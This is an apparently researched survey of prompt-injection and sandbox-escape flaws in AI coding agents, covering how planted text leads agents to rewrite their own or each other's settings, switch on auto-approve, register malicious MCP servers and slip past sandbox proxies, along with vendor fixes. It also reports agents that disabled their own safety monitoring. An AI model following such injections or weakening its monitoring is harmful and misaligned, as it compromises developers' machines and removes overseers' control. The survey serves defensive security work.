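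AWS's handling of the find flaw in Amazon Q was also inconsistent. It released a fix within two weeks and then asked the researcher to postpone publication so that it could assign a CVE. Four weeks later, according to Embrace The Red, it decided not to assign one because the attack "first requires system compromise". The researcher did not understand this reason. In the demonstration, the attacker compromised the machine by controlling a comment in a source file, with no other access to the machine.

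AWS published its bulletin on October 7, 2025, almost three months after the fix. It covered the find flaw and the DNS leak, and gave customers the version numbers they needed. But AWS described the attacks as requiring more from the victim than they had in the demonstrations. It said the find flaw required "an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file". The developer meant to open the file but did not know it was malicious, and developers normally have a chat session open when they use a coding assistant.

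The AWS bulletin's description of the DNS leak does not match the published demonstration. AWS wrote that a developer had to accept a suggestion produced by the injection and that the leak could expose metadata. In the demonstration, the developer accepted no suggestion, and the leak exposed a line from the project's .env file.

AWS did issue a CVE for the MCP flaw that Wiz reported, but the two companies still disagree about whether the attack requires the user's consent. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the attack "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". Wiz writes that there was "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check". AWS may have meant VS Code's own trust prompt for unfamiliar folders, but Wiz says Amazon Q started the MCP servers without checking the user's answer. Amazon's fix added a separate prompt for the servers, which suggests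 that the company no longer considered trust in the folder sufficient.

Anthropic has decided such cases both ways. It published an advisory about hooks even though the user had clicked through the dialog, and it issued CVEs for the flaws that took effect before the user could answer. But according to Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability*, it closed two later reports about Claude Code as informative. Anthropic compared the behaviour to a git feature that runs a program to supply passwords. Phoenix Security accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, because that feature has led to seven CVEs since 2020 and git's developers added protections after each one.

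Kwon's *It's not a bug, it's spec* reports a similar refusal by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft over attacks that rewrite the file that lists an agent's MCP servers. The vendors said that changing the file "requires explicit user permission". Kwon objects that this permission often amounts to having installed the editor.

Vendors also disagree. In July 2026, Wiz reported that malicious repositories could use symbolic links (files that point to other locations) to make agents write outside the workspace. Wiz informed the makers of six coding assistants. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high and fixed it, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*. These ratings make it hard to dismiss attacks that begin with a malicious repository as the user's responsibility.

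Much of the argument is about whether a flaw gets a CVE. A presentation at the security conference Black Hat (2026) counted 26 reports of command injection in 16 coding agents. Only seven had received CVEs, and five of those were not yet public. Without a CVE, companies may not learn that they need to update machines where automatic updates are off, even if the vendor has fixed the flaw. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reported that researchers at Pillar Security made this complaint in October 2026 about OpenCode, an open-source coding agent whose developers had fixed a critical code-execution flaw without announcing it.

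Amazon Q's new prompt addresses the researchers' main objection by showing the command that a project would run, but the developer now has the harder job of judging whether that command is safe. An attacker can name a malicious server after a database or build tool, and its command may look much like legitimate ones in other projects. A developer new to a project may have no way to know which servers it needs.

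## Agents that rewrite their own configuration

A malicious repository arrives with its configuration files already written. In another group of attacks, the project is harmless when the developer opens it, and the agent writes the dangerous settings itself after reading planted text. The attacks need three conditions:

1. The agent may write files in the workspace without asking.
2. One of those files stores the agent's permissions.
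3. The program obeys the changed file at once.

When all three conditions hold, an agent with permission to write files can do anything the program can do. For example, an agent that needs approval to run a command can edit the file that sets this requirement, then run the command without approval.

Each condition has good reasons behind it. A coding agent has to edit files, and a developer can usually undo a bad edit. Keeping settings in the project folder gives the whole team the same setup, and applying changes immediately saves a restart. A security review that looked at these decisions one at a time could easily have approved them all.

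Removing any one condition stops the attack. The program can require the user's approval before the agent edits a settings file, keep the permissions somewhere the agent cannot write, or ignore a changed file until the user confirms it.

MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the method as technique AML.T0081, *Modify AI Agent Configuration*. It includes switching off human oversight and changing an agent's system prompt, knowledge sources or connected tools. According to MITRE, such changes can outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration.

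An agent can also weaken its own limits with no attacker present. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### GitHub Copilot: from planted text to auto-approve mode

The best-documented attack of this kind exploits CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reports that Copilot could create and change files in the workspace without approval, and that it wrote its edits straight to disk. Rehberger then searched for security-relevant settings that VS Code reads from the project folder, and found one that turned off every confirmation. The setting was experimental, but it worked in the standard version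 of VS Code on Windows, macOS and Linux.

The attacker plants text in a source file, a web page, an issue or a tool's response. The text leads Copilot to add the auto-approve setting to the project's settings file, which Copilot creates if it doesn't exist. VS Code applies the change immediately, and Copilot then runs the attacker's command without asking the developer for approval.

In the demonstration, the developer asked Copilot about a source file and a calculator opened. Rehberger also showed that an attacker could use the same access to install malware and connect the machine to a remote-control server.

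VS Code showed the developer each edit, with buttons to keep or undo it. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which describes the company's own security assessment, explains that this didn't help because the file on disk had already changed when the buttons appeared. Choosing "undo" would have restored the old text, but it would not have reversed any command that had run in the meantime.

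GitHub's researcher used the same weakness to change how VS Code started an MCP server. The settings were in the user's settings file, outside the project, and a calculator opened before the researcher could review the edit. The test is dated May 28, 2025, a month before Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on June 29.

Microsoft reproduced Rehberger's attack. A few weeks later it said it was already tracking the problem and would patch it by August, which fits the date of GitHub's test. Microsoft published *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) on August 12 and rated the vulnerability's severity as Important.

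At least two other people found the flaw at about the same time. Rehberger credits Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and, more tentatively, Ari Marzouk, who also found the JSON schema leak. Persistent Security's *Part III* says the company reported the flaw in June 2025 and also found it in GitLab Duo, where GitLab patched it before opening its agent platform to the public. In Persistent Security's demonstration, the planted text was in a README, and the developer only had to ask Copilot to review the code. Because researchers found the flaw independently within weeks of each other, it is safer to assume that attackers could have found it too.

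GitHub found that the models often didn't follow planted instructions straight away, and that Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist them, though even it could be "reliably tricked". VS Code also set the models to give their most predictable output, so an injection that worked once tended to work again. Rehberger's version in invisible characters worked several times but was unreliable, partly because models often refused it. All these models are now old, but the flaw in the program would have been just as serious with a newer one, because one successful injection was enough to remove every later check.

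A VS Code release on September 11 included a wider fix. According to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now had to ask before editing common system folders, files outside the workspace, and dotfiles, which have names that begin with a dot and often hold settings. Rehberger had told Microsoft about other files that Copilot could edit to run code, including VS Code's list of automatic tasks. Blocking changes to the auto-approve setting alone would have left those files open to editing.

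The same release renamed the auto-approve setting, did not carry over users' old choices, and added a warning the first time the setting was about to take effect. VS Code's developers made these changes mainly because people had been turning the setting on without thinking about the consequences, but the changes also help against injection. A line that an attacker had planted under the old name would stop working. A line under the new name would bring up the warning, giving the user a chance to notice even if the attacker had found a way past the confirmation for edits.

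### Amp, Cursor and Kiro: adding a server instead of removing a prompt

A prompt-injected agent that can change its list of MCP servers can run an attacker's code without turning off its approval prompts. The agent's program itself runs the command that starts each server, so the agent doesn't have to request a shell command.

Amp, a coding agent built by Sourcegraph, had both weaknesses. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* explains that an injected agent could add commands to Amp's allowlist or register a malicious MCP server, which Amp started immediately. Amp stored these settings in the user's own VS Code settings file, outside the project. Rehberger considers that a good choice in general, because most agents can write only inside the project folder. But Amp could write outside it without approval, so storing the settings there did not protect them. Rehberger found the flaw in early July 2025,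 and Sourcegraph fixed it within days.

According to NIST's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited an existing dotfile but not before it created a new one. If a project had no list of MCP servers, the agent could create one without approval. A rule like this protects a developer's existing settings from accidental damage, but it doesn't stop an attacker from having the agent add a new settings file. Claude Code's sandbox later had a similar gap, CVE-2026-25725, when a settings file was missing.

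*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes how the security company Aim Labs exploited the Cursor flaw. The attacker posted a message in a public Slack channel, and Cursor read it through an MCP server that the developer had connected to Slack. Cursor then suggested an edit to its list of MCP servers. As in Copilot, the edit was saved to disk before the developer responded to it, and Cursor started the new server even if the developer rejected it.

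Aim Labs reported this on July 7, 2025, and Cursor merged a fix the next day. Abu places the file in the user's home folder and gives the fixed version as 1.3, while NIST describes a file in the workspace and gives 1.3.9. These differences matter to anyone checking whether they are protected.

Kiro, Amazon's code editor, needed separate fixes for two files. One was a workspace settings file that, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, contained an allowlist of trusted commands and that the agent could edit without approval. A prompt injection could make the agent add an entry that marked every command as trusted. By August 5, 2025, AWS had released version 0.1.42, which moved the allowlist to the user's profile.

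But Kiro could still change its list of MCP servers. In *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, Fishbein (2026) found that the list was stored outside the workspace, in the user's home folder, and that Kiro could edit it without approval and then start any server on it. Kiro sometimes showed a pop-up asking the user to approve the changed configuration, but loaded the configuration whatever the user answered.

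In Fishbein's test, the developer asked Kiro to fetch what looked like ordinary programming documentation and approved the visit to an unfamiliar address. Hidden text on the page led Kiro to register a server that sent the computer's name, the user's name and the type of system to the researchers. The attack worked within one or two attempts. However, the developer's request told Kiro to follow the page's instructions, which gave the model a reason to obey the hidden ones. The attack might have been harder if the developer had asked only for a summary, but Kiro would still have lacked the check.

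Fishbein and Eran Segal of Kodem Security reported the flaw on February 11, 2026. On April 3, AWS told them that the latest release contained a fix but did not give its version number, so they tested version 0.11.130 and found it patched. AWS issued no CVE for either of Kiro's flaws.

Vendors have removed each of the three conditions in different ways.

| Fix | Example | Condition it removes |
|---|---|---|
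| Ask before the agent edits or creates a settings file | VS Code since version 1.104 | The agent writes without asking |
| Make the configuration folder read-only | Codex's sandbox | The agent writes without asking |
| Keep the allowlist in the user's profile | Kiro since version 0.1.42 | The agent's permissions are in a workspace file |
| Warn the user before auto-approve mode takes effect | VS Code since version 1.104 | The program obeys the change at once |
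| Require the user to trust an MCP server before it starts | VS Code | The program obeys the change at once |

Asking before an edit is the easiest of these to add to an existing product, but it covers only the agent's editing tools, and a shell command or script can change the same file. Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that the list of pending edits omits changes made through terminal commands and scripts. VS Code has a separate check for commands that write files, but Microsoft says that by default it requires approval only for writes outside the workspace and can miss some. A read-only folder is stronger because the sandbox also stops scripts from writing to it.

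Moving permissions out of the project has also become more common. In VS Code's current Copilot sessions on a developer's own machine, saved approvals for commands and web addresses sync with the user's settings, and VS Code does not copy workspace settings into them. This is less convenient for teams, which can no longer share such approvals through the repository.

### Where an agent's own configuration ends

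Marzouk's survey of AI code editors shows that a rule against agents editing their own configuration is too narrow to solve the problem. The Hacker News reported in December 2025 that Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which received CVEs, and that every product tested was affected.

The survey also includes attacks in which the agent edits the code editor's settings. Editors run many other programs, such as tools that check code for mistakes, and some settings specify where those programs are located. An injected agent can change such a setting so that the editor runs the attacker's file instead. The agent doesn't change its own permissions or ask to run a command, so the developer may see no approval prompt, as in the schema leak.

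Cursor fixed its version of this flaw, CVE-2025-54130, but attackers could still use a different settings file. Editors based on VS Code can also read settings from a workspace file, which records the folders a developer has open together. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-61590* (2025), the editor sometimes creates this file automatically, and a prompt-injected agent could write the dangerous settings there. Cursor fixed this second flaw in version 1.7.

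Microsoft patched the same kind of flaw in Copilot, tracked as CVE-2025-64660. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) lists a severity score of 8.0 and no known exploitation, and records Microsoft's view that exploitation was less likely.

Even a complete list of protected files can fail if the program compares file names incorrectly. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory*, a summary of Cursor's flaws from October 2025, includes CVE-2025-59944, in which the check for protected files was case-sensitive. The usual file systems on Windows and macOS are not, so a file name with different capitalization could get past the check and reach the same protected file.

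Copilot's check on sensitive files could also be bypassed by moving a file. *RCE in VSCode Copilot Chat* (ahacker1, 2026) reports that one of Copilot's editing tools could move a file as well as change it, but the check covered only the file's original location. The agent could therefore edit a harmless file and save it as a sensitive one without the confirmation that VS Code had introduced to prevent such attacks. An attacker could plant the text in an issue, and the attack began when a maintainer clicked a button to have the agent work on that issue. In the demonstration, the attacker obtained the maintainer's GitHub access token. The attack worked only with models that had access to that editing tool, which included several of OpenAI's but not Anthropic's.

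These cases suggest that a file needs protection if some program will act on it without a further decision by the developer, whether or not it belongs to the agent. Such files include editor and git settings, lists of MCP servers and shell startup files.

The test leaves out some files that an attacker can also use to run code. A coding agent has to be able to edit a project's build scripts and tests, and the developer or the agent will probably run them soon afterwards. An approval prompt may appear then, but it will usually show a familiar command, not the changed file it runs. Asking before every edit to such files would make the agent tiresome to use, so limiting what the scripts can access is more practical than protecting the files.

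### Agents that edit each other's settings

Many developers use two agents on the same project, for instance one to write code and another to check it. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, from September 2025, shows that barring each agent from editing its own configuration doesn't protect this setup, because either agent may be able to edit the other's.

In Rehberger's demonstration, a prompt injection led Copilot to add a malicious MCP server to Claude Code's configuration. When the developer next used Claude Code, it read the changed configuration and ran the attacker's code. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's settings, so one injection could compromise both agents.

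VS Code's release of September 11 should have made at least some of these edits harder, since many of the files involved are dotfiles. Rehberger wrote that Copilot could still create and change these files, but he gave no version number, so the demonstration may have used an earlier release. Anthropic's fix of September 22, 2025 made Claude Code require the user's approval before starting any MCP server from a project, but a settings file can also contain allow rules for commands.

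Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix but said it might look into improving its protections. That decision can be defended because the attack needs a second agent and a developer who later starts it, and the product that runs the attacker's code may belong to another company. But every vendor can use the same reasoning, since the first agent's maker can say its agent only wrote a file and the second's can say its agent only followed the developer's settings.

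Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, observed that sensibly designed agents had by then restricted changes to their own settings, and that running several agents together removed this protection. Willison resolved to run such tools in a locked-down container. A container would limit what a hijacked agent could reach on the rest of the machine, but it would not separate two agents that share a project folder inside it.

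Six months later, the problem remained in newer products. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code and Codex on Linux. Both now usually refused direct requests to weaken their own settings, but each would still weaken the other's. Codex had complied with direct requests to weaken its own settings only two minor versions earlier.

Kaplan first put the instructions for both agents in one file, but the agents tended to recognise an attack. When each agent saw only the instructions that concerned the other, both complied. Each agent seems to have treated its own settings as sensitive because it could identify their purpose, but treated the other agent's settings as ordinary project files.

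Codex's sandbox did not prevent this either. It made Codex's own configuration folder read-only but left the rest of the project writable, including Claude Code's settings. Codex wrote to those settings without having to escape the sandbox, and Claude Code, which ran without a sandbox by default, would load them later.

Security researchers call a program in Claude Code's position a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges gets to use its own privileges on their behalf. Kaplan compares the attack to an old one on PowerShell, a Windows command shell that runs a user's personal script when it starts. A program with few privileges can edit that script and wait for the user to open PowerShell as an administrator. With coding agents, the attacker may gain a weaker approval policy, wider file access, or an automated environment where nobody is watching.

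Claude Code and Codex both support managed settings, which let a company set limits that a project's files cannot override and can forbid the most permissive modes. Kaplan points out that these limits are off by default in both products, and that a company has to configure them separately for every agent that might handle untrusted code. If the company restricts only one agent, the other can still run with whatever settings the first has written.

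According to Microsoft's current documentation, VS Code disables its built-in Claude and Codex sessions when an organisation's managed Copilot settings apply. This reduces the number of agents that share a project inside the editor, but may not affect an agent that a developer runs in a separate terminal.

Rehberger recommends that vendors make each agent's configuration inaccessible to other agents, and that agents at least ask before they write to any dotfile or dot-folder. The second suggestion is cruder but easier to adopt, because a vendor doesn't need to know where every other agent keeps its settings.

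### Instruction files and changes that outlast the session

A rule about dotfiles misses some of the files that influence an agent most. Files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md hold a project's standing instructions, but their names do not begin with a dot. The VS Code release that began asking for confirmation before the agent edited dotfiles also began loading AGENTS.md automatically. Under the default rules in its release notes, the agent could still have edited AGENTS.md in the main project folder without asking, although developers could add files to the list that needed confirmation.

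Changing an instruction file changes how the model receives the attacker's text, though it gives the agent no new permissions. Text that the agent reads on a web page arrives as a tool result, but if the agent copies it into an instruction file, it will arrive in later sessions as part of the project's own guidance. Liu and colleagues placed their injections in such files, and their high success rates suggest how much this placement helps an attack.

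In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that reviews the agent's actions also reads CLAUDE.md, so an injection written into that file would reach both the agent and the classifier in the next session.

A related technique in MITRE's catalogue, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, covers instructions that an attacker inserts into an agent's memory or the earlier messages of a conversation. A changed instruction file fits both this description and that of a configuration change. The overlap is mostly a matter of classification, but clean-up depends on where the text is stored. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier messages but leaves the changed file in place.

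Updating the agent may not help either, because a fix that makes it ask before editing a settings file prevents new changes but doesn't necessarily find a server or an allow rule that an attacker has already added. A developer who suspects an injection has to check the editor's settings and the configuration of every agent used on the project. Git will show changes to a shared instruction file, but not changes in the user's home folder or in personal settings files that the project tells git to ignore.

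A changed instruction file can also affect other developers on the project. If one developer commits it, colleagues receive it with their next update, and their agents read it too. Rehberger and Persistent Security both describe how planted text could spread this way if it contains an instruction for agents to copy it into other files and projects.

Persistent Security demonstrated one such step, in which an injection in a submodule (a repository included inside another) copied itself into the main project. This is well short of an outbreak, because the text still has to get into a shared repository, where a reviewer could notice it, before it reaches other developers. Rehberger points out that an attacker who already has code execution could push the change directly, without the developer, so a project that accepts changes without review has less protection.

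## Sandboxes and limits on network access

Many of the fixes described so far make an agent ask before it does something risky. This works only if the developer reads the request, recognises the danger and refuses. A sandbox's limits apply even if a hijacked model tries to run a harmful command and the developer approves it.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't show how often users would refuse a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused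 it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who reached their fiftieth prompt may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify replacing prompts with its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the refusal rate in real work would have to be several times higher than in the study before anyone could rely on prompts.

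Worrying about security doesn't seem to make developers more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets. Yet among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more of these approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

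Even an attentive developer can't judge some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information. In one case, the agent asked to run a set-up script without showing what the script would do. A sandbox would apply the same limits to that script as to any other command.

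Many developers have stopped answering permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these users had allowed either every command or an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

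In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Claude stole the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt. The instructions came from the user, so there was no suspicious outside text for the model to detect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic work against such an attack.

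When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may request permission to run it again outside, and a careless approval removes the protection. An allow rule that matches the command approves the second attempt without a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, but in other modes a rule that a developer wrote months ago to avoid prompts can also let commands run outside the sandbox. Developers can turn these retries off.

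### A stolen key with one limit missing

A sandbox's file and network limits depend on each other. Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent to steal the SSH key in a developer's home folder.

If the sandbox limits only where commands can write, the command can read the key and send it to the attacker. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole disk, and OpenAI describes a similar default for Codex. The developer could block access to the folder that holds the key, but the project may contain other secrets that its tests need, such as a database password, and the agent could still read and send those.

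If the sandbox limits only the network, the command can't send the key directly, but it can read it and add a line to a file that the developer's shell runs on start-up. When the developer next opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox and sends the key. Anthropic lets users turn off the file limits and keep the network limits, but warns that a command could then use shell start-up files or Claude Code's own settings to widen its access.

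If a sandbox blocks both network access and writes outside the project, an injected command can't send a stolen key or plant something elsewhere on the machine to send it later. It could still copy the key into the project's code, which the developer might then publish. *Tracekit Box* (2026) identifies three things a coding agent needs that can also do harm: network access, credentials, and a way to hand back its work. Sandboxes usually control network access much better than the other two.

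Keeping the key away from the agent would be safer still. When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, configured secrets are available during setup, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code has a masking option that gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real credential. A proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real credential when a command contacts an approved server. A hijacked agent can still misuse the credential on that server, for instance to delete a repository, but it never has the real credential to send elsewhere.

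Masking depends on an experimental feature that lets the proxy read encrypted traffic. The developer also has to list each credential, because Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to protect. On macOS, the sandbox blocks a masked file completely, so a program that needs the file to log in stops working.

### What coding agents isolate by default

By late 2026, the main coding agents offered similar limits on shell commands, but not all of them turned those limits on by default. Codex uses its sandbox by default. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, also sandboxes its terminal and web-fetching tools by default, according to Zed. In Cursor, whether the sandbox is on depends on the run mode, and in Claude Code the developer has to turn it on.

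| Agent | What commands can write by default | Network access by default | Who can widen the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | Project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer added | No approved domains at first; a new one needs approval | The developer; also the project's settings, unless an administrator requires the sandbox |
| Codex | Workspace and temporary folders | Off | The developer, within any limits set by an administrator |
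| Cursor, in a sandboxed run mode | Workspace and temporary folders | Blocked until settings open it | The developer and the project's settings, within any limits set by an administrator |
| Zed | Project folders | Off | The developer, for one action, one conversation or always |

All four protect some files inside the folders that commands can write to. Zed protects git's data, and Codex protects both git's data and its own configuration. Cursor protects parts of git's configuration, VS Code's settings folder and its own sensitive files. Anthropic's list is the longest and includes Claude Code's settings, the project's list of MCP servers, shell start-up files and the settings folders of other code editors. No allow rule can lift this protection, although a developer can turn off the file limits altogether.

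These lists matter more because projects can supply their own sandbox settings. Cursor combines the project's list of extra writable folders with the user's. It also combines their lists of approved domains, unless a team administrator has set one that replaces both. An attacker could therefore use a repository's settings to request weaker limits before the agent reads any planted text. Anthropic prevents projects from turning off file isolation but lets them loosen several other limits unless an administrator requires the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project could re-enable retries outside the sandbox even if the developer had disabled them in their user settings.

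Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its limits on reading files don't apply to Claude Code's own file-reading tool, and its list of approved domains doesn't apply to the web-fetching tool. Both tools follow the ordinary permission rules instead. Local MCP servers and hooks run with the developer's full access. To sandbox all of these, Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime.

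Claude Code's sandbox doesn't work directly on Windows, so commands there run without it. If the sandbox can't start on another system, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. This avoids interrupting work, but a developer who asked for a sandbox may not have one. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start when the sandbox can't.

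### A settings file that did not exist yet

Claude Code's Linux sandbox was supposed to stop commands from changing the program's settings. According to MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), the sandbox protected a project's personal settings file but did not protect the shared one if it was missing when Claude Code started. Malicious code inside the sandbox could then create the shared file, because its folder was writable.

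Creating the file had no immediate effect on the sandbox. But the file could contain a hook, and when the developer restarted Claude Code, the hook ran outside the sandbox with the developer's privileges. Like Cursor before it, Claude Code protected only the settings that already existed.

The flaw, CVE-2026-25725, has a severity score of 7.7, and CISA recorded no exploitation when the entry appeared on February 6, 2026. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.2. If a settings file is missing, Claude Code now puts an empty, read-only file in its place while a command runs, then deletes it. If the session ends abruptly, the empty file can remain, and Claude Code then can't save the developer's permission choices there.

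According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex protects its configuration folder within the workspace "when it exists as a directory". Codex may have the same flaw, or it may handle a newly created folder safely in some other way. Sandbox tests should include projects that have no settings yet, since most projects are in that state when a developer first uses an agent on them.

### A host name read in two ways

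From October 2025 to March 2026, an attacker could write a host name that Claude Code's sandbox proxy interpreted differently than the operating system did.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes how the bypass worked. The proxy checked the end of the hostname, found an approved domain and allowed the connection. The operating system read the hostname only up to a special character in the middle, so it connected to the attacker's server, which was named in the first part. The error was in the proxy that Anthropic had added, and the operating system's own barrier still worked.

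The flaw appeared only when the two components interpreted an unusual name differently, so a developer who tested the allowlist with an ordinary forbidden address would have seen the proxy block it. But a hijacked agent could have used the flaw to send out any secret it could read.

Security researcher Aonan Guan reported the flaw on April 3, 2026. Anthropic said it had already found the problem, committed a fix publicly on March 27 and released it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31, but Guan gives 2.1.90 as the first safe version. Guan objected that Anthropic had issued no CVE and had not mentioned the flaw in its release notes, so users had no way to learn that their network limits had been unreliable for five months.

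Because of an earlier flaw in the same sandbox, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it. Anthropic fixed the flaw on November 26, 2025. It did receive a CVE, but under the name of the underlying library, which many Claude Code users wouldn't recognise.

Similar gaps between what a proxy checks and where a program connects are hard to remove completely. Anthropic warns that its proxy relies on the host name the program supplies and, by default, doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Code in the sandbox might therefore name an approved site and reach another one hosted by the same provider. Codex's optional network filter checks whether a host name points to a private address, but the address can change between the check and the connection. OpenAI says the check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

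### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven ways to cross the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) says that the agent rarely had to break the sandbox itself. In four of the cases, the agent wrote a file that the sandbox allowed it to write, and a program outside the sandbox then acted on that file.

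| Product | What the agent wrote | What happened outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A changed Python interpreter in the project | The editor's Python extension ran it while looking for interpreters | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git data in a folder with an unexpected name | The editor's git extension started a program named there | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hooks in Claude Code's format | Cursor ran their commands | Fixed in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
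| Antigravity | A list of editor tasks | The editor ran a task by itself | Google rated it difficult to exploit |

Editors run these helpers throughout the day, and a developer would hardly notice them. A Python extension has to determine which version of Python a project uses, and the simplest way is to run the interpreter. This was reasonable when the developer had installed the interpreter, but the extension had no way to detect that an agent had since replaced it.

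Another finding was that sandboxed agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could send requests to Docker, a background service that runs containers and has wide access to the machine. The agents could use Docker to do things their own sandboxes forbade. The remaining two findings were more familiar mistakes. Codex treated a git command as safe because of its name, much as Amazon Q had treated `find`, and Antigravity's macOS sandbox blocked only a list of known dangers. OpenAI fixed the git flaw and paid a high-severity bounty for it.

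Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their rating, partly because an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a repository that contained an injection. Although this requirement is a fair guide to how often the attack might happen, it is a weak reason to discount a sandbox escape, because a sandbox exists for cases in which an injection has already worked.

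Pillar sells the remedy it prefers, a product that monitors what agents write and which programs then use it. The vendors' fixes still support its main point, because Cursor changed its product in response to three such cases.

### What may leave the sandbox

A sandbox can contain a hijacked agent only if commands inside it cannot create or change any file that programs outside will act on without checking. Otherwise, the agent can put instructions in such a file and wait for a program with more privileges to carry them out. This lets the attacker get around the limits on the agent's own commands, even if every limit works perfectly.

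The same condition applies to requests. A host name sent to a proxy, or a message sent to Docker, also starts inside the sandbox and causes something to happen outside it. In the host-name flaw, the proxy did perform a check, but for a check to be useful, the program that acts on the data afterwards must also read it the same way as the program that checked it.

Vendors can make *W* smaller by protecting more files. NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers it mandatory to block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the workspace, and writes to configuration files anywhere. However, an agent must be able to write to most files inside the workspace, so the vendor has to list the exceptions, which requires knowing what else runs on the developer's machine. Cursor now protects Claude Code's settings files as well as its own. Anthropic's list includes the settings folders of VS Code and JetBrains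 editors but not those of Codex or Cursor, so a developer who uses several agents may still have some settings files unprotected.

Vendors can also make *T* smaller. An editor could run its Python and git helpers under the same limits as the agent, so that a planted program would have no more access there than the agent does. It could also ask the developer before acting on a task or hook that the agent has changed. Cohen and colleagues recommend both measures, and suggest that tools record whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file. Without that record, an editor has no good way to distinguish the developer's automation from an attacker's.

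An agent still has to be able to edit tests and build scripts. The safest approach is to run these in the sandbox too, and to review changes before they leave the sandbox, particularly changes to build scripts and to the automated jobs that start when someone pushes code to a shared repository.

### Broken builds, exceptions and allowlists

Strict limits interfere with ordinary work. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes Cursor's sandbox and notes that many basic build and test commands need unexpected privileges, which a naive sandbox would block. Cursor's agents also tended to repeat a blocked command without changing anything. The developers changed the error message to include the limit responsible and, in some cases, a recommendation that the agent ask for more access. Agents then recovered better, but users have to judge the requests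 for more access.

Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and on macOS neither does git over SSH. The usual remedy is to exclude the command from the sandbox, which gives it the developer's full access. Anthropic warns that if an excluded command runs a script in the project or takes instructions from a file there, Claude can edit that file and then run the command outside the sandbox. A developer who only wanted to fix a build may therefore recreate the weakness that Pillar found. If the command only needs access to one more folder or server, granting that access is safer than excluding the command.

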